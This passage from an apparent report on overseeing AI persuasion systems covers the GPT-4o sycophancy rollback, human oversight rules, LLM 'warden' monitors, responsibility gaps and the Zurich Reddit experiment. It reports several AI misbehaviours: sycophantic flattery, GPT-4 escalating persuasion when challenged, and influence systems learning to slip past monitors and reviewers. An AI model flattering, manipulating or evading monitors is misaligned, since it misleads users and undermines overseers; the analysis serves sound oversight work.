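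Dickinson (2026) makes a similar reply to the legal version of the argument. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that general law, such as the rules on fraud and liability for injuries, can govern new technologies without being rewritten for each one. Laws written for one technology tend to date quickly, and large companies often shape them to their own advantage. A ban on fraud applies equally to every version of a model, but courts mostly act after the harm, and somebody has to prove it. That would be difficult for a voter whose opinion an AI system had moved by a point or two. Gary Marchant, a law professor, prefers "soft law", meaning standards and codes that are not legally binding. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he calls it an imperfect tool but better than the alternatives. Organisations can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a statute,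 though a company can also ignore a code more easily.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 is a useful test of these arguments because the company and journalists both documented what happened. OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses a weighted mix of reward signals. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

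The update, known internally as HH, did well in automated tests and in a small user trial. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that trial users preferred HH and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

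In OpenAI's milder account, some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but sycophancy was not on their list of things to check. The company had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
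| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable; late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The review lag was about three days, and the whole correction took about five. That is much faster than an audit or a court case, partly because users complained loudly. The model still had time to reach many people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

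A milder form of the fault lasted much longer. The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to preserve improvements in maths, science and coding. Altman had been receiving strange emails since March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human had. In August, OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less flattering.

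More reviewers might not have shortened the months-long delay. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI studied a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. But at that rate, a random sample of about 4,300 users has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such person, whom reviewers could notice if they read enough of each user's chats. In the spring, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

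The case gives only limited support to the claim that people are too slow. GPT-4o changed every couple of months, but staff noticed something wrong before the release and lacked the authority to stop it. The case also raises doubts about whether governing the objective is enough. People at OpenAI chose the new reward signal deliberately, and its effect became clear only in combination with other changes.

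Collingridge expected late control to be expensive and slow. Returning to an older model took OpenAI only about a day, but the commercial side was harder. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the second half of the dilemma in terms of the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

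### Ways of slowing a system

If review can't go faster, a company or regulator can try to slow the system down. Engineers have measured some of the performance that rankers lose when they are updated less often. Using a public dataset of ad clicks, Liu and colleagues simulated updates at different intervals and measured how often the model scored a clicked ad above an unclicked one. It did so 79.80 percent of the time with updates every half hour and 79.66 percent with updates every five hours. In *X-split Argus*, a model's advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points for each day without an update. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) reports a larger loss after a long delay, with a six-month-old model losing 3.4 points of its gain.

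Those figures suggest that a one-day delay is tolerable, but the effect varies. In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, continuous training beat ordinary batch training by 14 to 18 percent on the same kind of measure. Yu and colleagues cite industry studies in which delays of more than five minutes measurably reduced engagement. The researchers were building faster systems, so they had a reason to emphasise the harm from delay. Lost engagement also hurts the company first, and users may not miss it.

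A company can use a staged release, giving each new version to 1 percent of users before everyone else gets it. With 10 million conversations a day, a fault in 1 in 10,000 would then affect about 10 conversations a day instead of 1,000, and reviewers would still have 100,000 to sample from. Staged release delays the new version for most users and puts the first ones at risk. A short trial can also miss harm that builds up over weeks.

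OpenAI's trial of HH was a stage of this kind, and its results counted in the update's favour. The company has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when trial results look good, and said it might add an "alpha" phase for people who volunteer to give feedback. But volunteers may not resemble the users most at risk, and a trial can stop a bad release only if someone has decided which results would count as bad.

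Requiring a person to approve every hourly update would mean 8,760 approvals a year, and most would become formalities. A more realistic rule would allow routine retraining without approval but require it for a new objective, a new source of data or a looser limit. OpenAI concluded after its April changes that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Its thumbs-up signal would have needed approval under this rule, but an official who examined the changes one at a time might have approved them all, since each looked good separately.

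The approver therefore has to test the combined system, which takes longer and delays every change, including safety fixes. The number of proposals may also grow, because Meta already uses AI agents to help test ranking changes.

A law could forbid changes to feeds and chatbots for, say, four weeks before an election. This would prevent last-minute changes that favour one side and give researchers a steadier system to study. But it would also lock in any existing slant, such as the conservative shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X.

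It is also unclear what a freeze should cover. A ranker with a fixed model still responds to each user's latest clicks and to new posts, and a chatbot still adapts within a conversation. Freezing those responses would mean switching off much of the service. The law would also need an exception for urgent repairs, or an update like HH, released the day before the freeze, would stay in place until after the vote. Companies could then try to describe other changes as repairs.

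When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message lengths and writing speeds, it lost its lead over coached debaters. Conversations stayed about as long, at 6.4 exchanges compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI, but the researchers were paying people to take part. Six replies at 92 seconds each take about nine minutes. Few people would wait that long for a recipe, so a cap on speed and length would have to apply only to persuasion, and someone would have to decide which conversations count as persuasion.

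A cap on answer length reduces the effect of each conversation but doesn't give reviewers more time between updates. The capped AI still matched the debaters, and unlike them it can talk to a million people at once. Some people also want a long answer, for example when comparing pensions.

**A budget for preference change.** Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move what people want, compared with what would have happened under some baseline. They write the gap at time t as:

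Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ] under π, E[θₜ] under π₀)

Here θₜ stands for a person's preferences at time t, π is the system's way of choosing what to show, and π₀ is the baseline. E means the expected value, and d is a measure of distance. A system is acceptable only if it meets both of these conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δmax for every t

B is the total budget for the gaps up to time T, and δmax is the largest gap allowed at any step. For the news app that learned to show alarming health stories, suppose the baseline is a feed with the newest stories first. Under the baseline, a reader would want to spend 10 percent of her reading time on alarming health stories. Under the app's ranking, the figure rises to 11, 12, 13 and then 14 percent over four weeks. The gaps are 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, which add up to 10. If B is 12 and δmax is 3, the app stays within its total budget but exceeds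 the limit for a single step in week four.

Kanwal and Tran intend δmax to limit the speed of change, but the formula limits Δ(t), the whole distance from the baseline. It therefore allows a jump of 3 points in one week but not a drift to 4 points over a year. Limiting speed would require comparing each gap with the one before. Averaging can also hide large changes. If a company applied the formula to all its readers together, and a tenth of them moved by 10 points while the rest didn't move, the gap would be only 1 point.

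The main difficulty is measurement, because nobody can observe preferences directly. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices that people would make in a fixed situation. A company would also have to keep some users on the baseline and wait for differences to appear, so the budget has its own review lag. The budget could also block welcome changes, such as helping someone out of an addiction, and Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for such cases.

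They leave the baseline, the distance measure and both limits open. A company that could choose its own baseline might pick last month's version of its ranker. Each release would then get the full allowance again, so readers could drift a long way over a year without any version breaking the rule.

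## What human reviewers can judge, and what automated monitors add

Slowing a system down gives reviewers more time, but they also have to be able to recognise faults. How well they can do that depends on their job, and laws and company policies use "human oversight" to mean at least three different jobs. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) lists the usual names for these jobs.

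| Name | The person's job | In the vaccination campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each output before it takes effect | An official reads every message before a resident gets it |
| Human on the loop | Watches the system run and can step in | An official follows bookings and complaints, and can pause the messages |
| Human in command | Sets the objective and the limits, and decides whether to use the system at all | The council decides what counts as success and which data are off limits |

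Nobody could approve every vaccination message. At 30 seconds per message, reviewing one hourly round to 400,000 residents would take each of the three officials about 1,100 hours. Approval is realistic for the property company's four adverts. An official with a dashboard can keep up, but sees only what the dashboard measures, and could miss that bookings might be rising because the messages have started to frighten people. The council has time to decide carefully, but it depends on others to find out what effects its rules have.

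Xie and Cullen point out that the standard examples of oversight come from regulated professions, such as a doctor who approves an algorithm's diagnosis. Most people encounter AI in feeds and recommendations, where oversight is "diffuse and largely invisible".

### What Article 14 requires, and of which systems

The EU's AI Act spells out what an overseer should be able to do. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people with that task must be able to:

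- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly describes a human on the loop who can also overrule individual outputs. It requires human confirmation in advance only for remote biometric identification, where two people generally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it. It doesn't cover who should choose a system's objective. Being able to reverse an output is also more useful for some systems than others. A bank can reopen a loan application that its software wrongly rejected, but a campaign that switches off a chatbot can't undo the conversations voters have already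 had with it.

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, many of which are listed in Annex III. Point 8(b) of the annex covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It leaves out tools whose output people never see directly, such as software for scheduling rallies. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to interpret this point, and its *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives many of the examples below.

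| System | High-risk under point 8(b)? |
|---|---|
| Software that chooses which voters see a political advert | Yes |
| Chatbot that argues for a candidate or policy on behalf of a campaign | Yes |
| App that matches voters with parties | Yes |
| General feed that also recommends political posts | No |
| Tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and send | No |
| Neutral chatbot that explains where and when to vote | No |
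| General chatbot with no safeguard against giving voting advice | Possibly |

According to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, a system must be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it" to be high-risk under this point of the draft, but nobody has to prove that it works, and it doesn't matter who uses it. If the property company used software to pick which residents saw its adverts before a referendum on housing, that software would probably be high-risk. The vaccination system, the pharmacy's app and most advertising would not be, at least under this point. General feeds are also outside it, so X's feed would presumably be excluded, even though Gauthier and colleagues found that it shifted some users' political attitudes. The European Partnership for Democracy wants the final text to cover feeds that a company has specifically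 tuned to promote or suppress electoral content, and to clarify when general chatbots are covered.

A party can use software to write thousands of messages, and the exclusion for drafting tools keeps that software outside the high-risk category because staff review and deliver the messages. Article 14 then doesn't apply, so it doesn't require anyone to make that review effective.

None of these high-risk rules apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The date for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. By that October, the European standards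 bodies had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission plans to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Regulators will also have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Regulators could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, or run an experiment by adding 50 misleading messages to a reviewer's queue and counting how many get through.

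### Why reviewers miss faults

Research on other automated systems suggests that human reviewers would approve many bad messages. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of this research. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they are more likely to agree with it if they see it before forming their own answer (anchoring). People who approve requests all day stop reading them closely. Routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and people don't easily switch to slower analysis halfway through a task. An overseer can therefore "remain aware" of automation bias, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, and still approve a bad message.

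The problem may get worse with time. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at the work they must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". A copywriter who has spent two years approving a machine's adverts might be worse at spotting a misleading one than they were on the first day. Their article is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from fields such as programming, so the size of this effect on people who review persuasive messages is unknown. Mitchell and colleagues recommend building pauses into the software, rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, and keeping up their skills.

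Rules that rely on human reviewers can also cause harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI, and Washington State demands "meaningful human review" of some decisions that use facial recognition. Such rules assume that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, but Green found that the vast majority of research contradicts this. The rules then give officials false confidence in faulty systems and let vendors and agencies blame front-line staff when something goes wrong.

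Green would replace this with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

This critique concerns people in the loop. Green's examples are judges and social workers who decide one case at a time with advice from software, and Green defines human oversight as judgement at the time of each decision. Green's alternative is close to the council's role in the vaccination campaign, with an added duty to produce evidence. It works less well for software that rewrites its messages every hour, because the public can't approve messages that don't exist yet and would have to approve the objective, the limits and a way of checking the results instead.

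Open-ended text is even harder to review. Someone can later check a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date, but Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that an essay or a recommendation has no agreed standard of correctness. It may leave out important evidence, and "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead". Their paper is about policing and presents an argument rather than an experiment, but the pension chatbot illustrates their point well, because a reviewer who checked its forty facts one by one would pass all of them.

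### When the reviewer is also the audience

Unlike a bridge inspector, someone who reviews an influence system may be persuaded by what she is inspecting, because the software produced or selected the text for its ability to change minds.

*How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, by Walsh, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees by researchers at MIT, Harvard and Warwick. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies. Many consultants asked the model to explain or justify its suggestions, as a careful overseer should.

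GPT-4's attempts at persuasion escalated as the consultants challenged its conclusion. The first replies added statistics and other information to support that conclusion. When the consultants persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of openness, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. One reply contained an apology for "the confusion" and a suggestion that the consultant had failed to provide any financial data. Kate Kellogg, one of the researchers, said that the consultants' attempts to validate the answers triggered the persuasion.

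Nobody had told the model to persuade anyone, which makes the result more worrying for systems whose operators want them to persuade. But the study covers one task and a model that is several generations old, and defending an answer is the right response when the answer is correct. Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, so the study is better evidence about the pressure on reviewers than about how often they give in.

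Models can also give in too easily. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may learn to treat a human challenge as a sign that it was wrong, and then abandon a correct answer. A reviewer therefore learns little about whether an answer is correct from whether the model defends or abandons it. The BCG study recommends checking facts outside the chat and using separate models, which it calls judge agents, to criticise the output.

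Most reviewers of an influence system would read logs instead of arguing with it, which avoids the escalation of a live argument. But they would still read the system's arguments, and participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' debating experiments were poor at spotting false claims. Trained reviewers should do better if their employer gives them time to look things up.

A reviewer can also misjudge a message because it doesn't affect them the way it affects its audience. The pharmacy's urgent message, for example, may look like an ordinary advert to a calm reviewer even though it works on anxious customers. Asking the people affected isn't a reliable substitute. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic models. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, in which people gave good ratings to exchanges that had left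 their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality.

Reviewers' decisions can teach a system to get past them. Suppose the vaccination software drafts 1,000 messages, of which 50 are crudely misleading and 50 subtly so. Reviewers reject 45 of the crude ones but only 10 of the subtle ones. Of the 45 misleading messages that go out, 40 are subtle. If the software then trains on approvals, it learns to mislead in ways reviewers miss. Rejections fall in the next round, and a manager could easily conclude that the messages have improved.

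Reviewers could probably reduce the danger by checking a plain list of a message's claims before reading the message itself, and by writing down their own verdict before seeing the system's justification. Research on anchoring supports the second habit, though it comes from other kinds of decisions.

### A second model that warns the user

A monitor is a second automated system that watches an influence system and warns users or reviewers. It can read every conversation without getting tired. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor could protect people during a conversation.

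In the study, 120 people recruited online each discussed four decisions with an AI. In two of the discussions, chosen at random, the AI was an adversary with a hidden goal, and in the others it gave honest help. Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could send them private notes after each of the AI's messages, but couldn't block or change anything. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

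Without a warden, the adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4 percent of the time. With one, it succeeded 30.4 percent of the time.

| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success with a warden (points) | Example of a false alarm about honest help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an investment | A fund with a high broker's fee | 45 | Emphasis on the best fund looked like steering |
| Giving a coding assistant access to files | The user's whole home folder | 39 | The website's own folder seemed too broad |
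| Choosing a plan to present to a board | The riskier plan | 38 | A case for the safer plan looked like steering |
| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 (not statistically significant) | New doubts about a candidate looked like manipulation |

The warden also made people warier of honest help. When the AI was benign, people made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a warden than without one. Some of that loss is less serious, because people in the file task who refused access to a folder usually offered the specific files instead. The loss in the investment task is more troubling, because the warden encouraged some people's fear of a bad outcome and treated sound advice about average returns as suspicious.

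Whether a warden does more good than harm depends on how common manipulation is. If a share p of conversations is manipulative, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the benefit and the harm are equal when:

35.0 × p = 8.6 × (1 − p)

This gives a p of about 0.20, so this warden would help on balance only if more than a fifth of conversations were manipulative. In 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are manipulative, it would prevent about 17 bad decisions and spoil about 82 good ones. If manipulation does ten times as much damage as a missed piece of good advice, the break-even share falls to 2.4 percent. A warden therefore makes more sense for decisions where manipulation could do serious damage, such as moving a pension, than for choosing a recipe.

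To compare wardens, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the human participants with language models and ran 16,212 simulated conversations in 14 scenarios. The adversary's success rate fell from 34.7 percent to 13.5 percent with a weak warden and 10.8 percent with one as capable as the adversary. Encouragingly, a monitor doesn't seem to need the most powerful model available. Full explanations cut the adversary's success rate by 23 points more than a fixed warning did. However, false alarms were worse than in the human study and reduced good decisions by 14.8 points. The simulated users also obeyed the warden far more readily than real people did, so the simulations are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect the public.

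The human study had only 120 participants, with two adversarial conversations each, so the overall fall of 35 points has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, if the groups were about equal in size. Each scenario had only about 30 adversarial conversations with a warden and 30 without. The participants' average age was under 30, and they made decisions about imaginary jobs and funds. They also used the warden for only one session. Someone who saw its notes every day might start to ignore them, like the reviewers who stop reading what they approve.

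A warden also monitors only one conversation, so it can't detect that the pharmacy's urgent message goes mainly to anxious people. Detecting that requires a different monitor, with access to records of who sees what and how they respond. A warden can't monitor a feed either, because a feed has no conversation to read.

### Does a monitor only move the problem?

Critics could say that a monitor just adds another system to oversee. It has its own designer, errors and influence on people. Participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and a bank could abuse that trust by offering a warden that called every rival's advice manipulative.

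Whoever chooses the monitor also chooses a definition of manipulation. Wachowiak and colleagues told their warden to look for tactics such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure after someone resists. The pension chatbot's barrage of accurate facts might not match any of those tactics until the customer objected. The researchers also warn that a warden could be more biased against some political or moral values than others. A company that profits from persuasion has a reason to pick a lenient monitor. Others could run monitors too, since a weak model can offer real protection, but they would need access to the conversations. That raises a privacy problem, which running the model on the user's own device could reduce.

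Most monitors give each conversation a score, and someone decides how high the score must be to raise an alarm. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer model trained to answer questions about another model's behaviour. Its AUROC was 0.907, which means it gives a randomly chosen faulty case a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one about 91 percent of the time. Some of its largest gains over other methods were on sycophancy. An AUROC of 0.907 is good, but it doesn't determine where to set the threshold.

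Take the chatbot with 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 reviewers, who can read 160,000 of them. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a monitor could run at either of these settings:

| Threshold | Manipulative conversations flagged | Honest conversations flagged | Total to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8,000 of 10,000 | 999,000 | 1,007,000 |
| High | 5,000 of 10,000 | 99,900 | 104,900 |

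With the high threshold, the reviewers can read every alarm. About 95 percent of the alarms are false, but the rest identify 5,000 manipulative conversations, compared with about 105 in a random sample of the same size. The monitor misses the other 5,000. With the low threshold, it misses only 2,000, but the company would need over six times as many reviewers. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much to spend and how much harm to accept, and it would be a mistake to leave that decision to the engineers who tune the monitor.

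A monitor can be easier to check than the system it watches, because testers can write test conversations and know in advance which ones contain manipulation. With about 400 planted cases of manipulation, they could estimate the share the monitor catches to within 5 percentage points. They could estimate its false-alarm rate the same way, using honest conversations. The company can also keep the monitor fixed while the influence system changes, so people don't have to repeat all the tests every hour. But testers plant only the kinds of manipulation they have thought of, and standard safety tests mostly missed the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

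An influence system can learn to avoid a monitor even if it gets no data about the monitor's alarms. The pharmacy's urgent message sells tests to 6 percent of anxious customers. Suppose a monitor starts warning these customers about the message, and sales fall to 3 percent. A gentler message that plays on the same fear without triggering the monitor sells to 4 percent. The bandit algorithm records only purchases, so it switches to the gentler message. The alarms stop and sales recover a little, but the company can't tell from alarms or sales whether the manipulation has ended or become harder to detect.

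When Williams and colleagues filtered their booking chatbot's training data, it adapted in much the same way. The adversary in the warden study didn't learn between conversations, so the study can't show how long a warden would remain effective against a system that retrains on its successes.

A company could keep a second monitor in reserve and never let its alarms affect users, training or the choice of which version to release. If the everyday monitor stopped raising alarms while the reserve monitor kept raising them, the system would probably have adapted to the everyday one. The reserve monitor would need a different design, or the same tactic might evade both. It would stop being useful if anyone used it to choose between versions, because that would favor versions that evade it.

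### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving monitors the jobs that need coverage and speed, and giving people the ones that involve deciding what matters.

| Task | Monitor | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading output | Scans everything and flags suspicious cases | Read the flagged cases, plus a random sample of the rest |
| Checking facts | Compares each claim with an approved list | Write the list and rule on new claims |
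| Finding vulnerable groups | Compares who gets which message and how they respond | Choose the groups to compare and judge whether a difference is harmful |
| Urgent danger | Warns the user or pauses the conversation | Decide in advance what justifies a pause, and review each one |
| Testing the monitor | None | Plant known cases, set the threshold and replace a monitor that fails |

For the vaccination campaign, a monitor would hold back any message with a claim that wasn't on the doctor's list. The three officials would read the held messages and a random sample of those that went out. The sample could reveal frightening messages made entirely of approved claims. Once a month, the officials would check whether bookings had risen mainly among people who had complained of being scared. They would also need the authority to pause the campaign themselves, which OpenAI's staff did not have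 over the flattering update.

The random sample matters because automation bias applies to monitors too. Officials who read only flagged messages would come to treat everything else as safe. In the example with 1,000 reviewers, the high threshold leaves time to read about 55,000 unflagged conversations a day. Around 28 of those would be manipulative, and people could learn from them what the monitor is missing.

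Direct warnings to users need more caution because the warden spoiled many good decisions. In everyday shopping chats, where most advice is presumably harmless, a monitor's alarms should usually go to reviewers. Interrupting the user is easier to justify when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, as when the user is moving a pension or handing over private files.

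## Who is answerable when no person chose the message

Monitors and reviewers will miss some harmful messages, and the people harmed will want to know who is responsible. "Responsible" can mean several things.

Suppose a lender hires a marketing agency to sell short-term loans. The agency uses a developer's language model to write adverts, and a social network delivers them. The software's objective is to get as many completed applications as possible. Over a few weeks, it learns that people who have just lost their jobs often apply late at night if the advert tells them the offer ends at midnight. The offer doesn't end at midnight. One man borrows $2,000 because of this line and can't pay it back. Nobody at the four companies wrote the line, read it or knew who was seeing it.

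The advert caused the man's debt, in the sense that he wouldn't have borrowed without it. Someone is to blame only if they acted wrongly and had no good excuse. A company is legally liable if a court or regulator can make it pay or face another penalty. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify what happened, owed to someone who can impose consequences.

A person can have one of these without the others. A careful driver who hits a child running out between parked cars has caused an injury but isn't to blame. An employer who did nothing wrong may have to pay for an accident that a careless employee caused. A minister may owe parliament an explanation for a failure in an office she has never visited.

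### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a "responsibility gap", because their makers can no longer predict or control what the machines do. Applied to the loan advert, the argument goes like this:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they knew what was causing it and could control it.
2. Nobody knew about the midnight line or chose it.
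3. So nobody is to blame.
4. So nobody has to answer for the harm.

The first premise is too generous, because ignorance can itself be negligent. A landlord who never tests the smoke alarms can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know they were broken. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test, under which someone is careless if they skip a precaution and

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose it would have cost the agency $5,000 to compare who was getting which advert. If there was a 10 percent chance that the software would exploit people in trouble, costing them $200,000, then P × L is $20,000. That is more than $5,000, so the agency should have checked.

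Nobody knows P very precisely, but the agency only had to foresee harm of that general kind, not the midnight line itself. Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that chatbots trained on user ratings can learn to single out vulnerable people, so a company that now trains software on people's reactions has had fair warning. A company that did the same in 2015 would have a better excuse.

The second premise is true of the message but leaves out the objective. Somebody at the agency decided to reward completed applications, let the software make any claim, and didn't rule out targeting people who had lost their jobs. Similarly, a sales manager who pays her staff only by commission and never asks how they sell creates the conditions for lying, even though she doesn't choose any particular lie.

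This reply is weaker when the people in charge have chosen sensibly. Suppose the health department rewards only booked appointments, restricts its software to claims a doctor has approved, and reads a sample of messages every day. If a frightening message still reaches a resident, there may be nobody to blame. The same could happen when several reasonable choices combine badly, as in the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users, although staff had noticed a problem before the release.

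Even then, the fourth step doesn't follow. In many countries, manufacturers that took reasonable care must still compensate people injured by their defective products. One justification is that a company that profits from a risk should pay for it, and another is that the company can insure itself more easily than its customers can. Critics reply that it is unfair to make people pay for something that wasn't their fault, and that the health department might stop sending useful messages for fear of liability. Both are good reasons to limit no-fault liability to compensation and keep punishment for people who did something wrong. The department would still owe residents an explanation.

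The gap is therefore real but fairly small. It covers blame, in cases where everyone took reasonable care.

### Many hands

The loan advert raises a different difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. When many people contribute to an outcome, each may have done only a little, and none may have seen the whole. Each company involved in the advert can defend itself with a true statement. The developer can say that it sells a general-purpose model, the social network that it delivers whatever advertisers pay for, the agency that the lender wanted more applications, and the lender that it hired the agency for its expertise.

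Asking who could have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it most cheaply and who profited helps to sort out the claims.

| Party | Could it foresee the harm? | What could it have done? | How did it profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Only in general terms | Train the model not to invent deadlines | Fees for using the model |
| Platform (the social network) | Yes, it can see who gets which advert | Stop loan adverts from targeting people who have lost their jobs | A payment for each click |
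| Advertiser (the lender) | Yes, it sees who fails to repay | Supply a list of permitted claims; check incomes before lending | Interest and charges |
| Operator (the agency) | Yes, it sets the objective and can read the adverts | Read a sample; change the objective | A fee, perhaps with commission |

The answers don't all point to the same company. The agency could have caught the false deadline by reading a few adverts, but it would have struggled to find out who was seeing them, which the network could have done easily. The lender approved the loan and made the most money from the man's mistake, so it seems fair for him to claim against the lender first and for the lender to recover part of the cost from the others.

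Dividing the loss equally among the four companies would weaken each one's reason to prevent it. Suppose the network could prevent $80,000 of expected harm by spending $30,000. If the four split the loss, each expects to pay $20,000, so none has a reason to spend $30,000 alone. If the network had to bear the whole loss, it would pay for the precaution. The four could also agree to share the cost of the precaution, but they would first have to know about the danger and trust each other's figures.

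### An experiment on Reddit

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when a person has approved every message. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post opinions there for others to challenge, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a method in which language models drafted 16 replies to a post, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay, usually of around 15 minutes. For one group of posts, a model first read the user's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

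Personalised comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time and generic ones 17 percent, compared with 3 percent for comments by ordinary users. Comments from a model trained on past delta-winning comments earned one 9 percent of the time. The researchers discarded posts that were later missing from the forum, so these figures leave out more than half of the 1,061 posts that received comments.

Some of the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers falsely told the model that users had given informed consent, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

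This case left no responsibility gap. The researchers chose the aim and the method, and they say one of them reviewed every comment to keep out anything harmful or unethical. If so, a person approved the comments from the invented counsellor.

It was less clear who had approved the experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved it, and the university at first stood by that approval. Ho (2025) reported that the committee belonged to the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences and had reviewed the study as one of four in a larger project. But a spokesperson quoted by iAfrica said the researchers were responsible for their own project. The committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and advised telling participants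 as much as possible. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers didn't follow the committee's recommendations. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions were "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). When journalists wrote to the researchers at an anonymous email address, the researchers referred all questions to the university.

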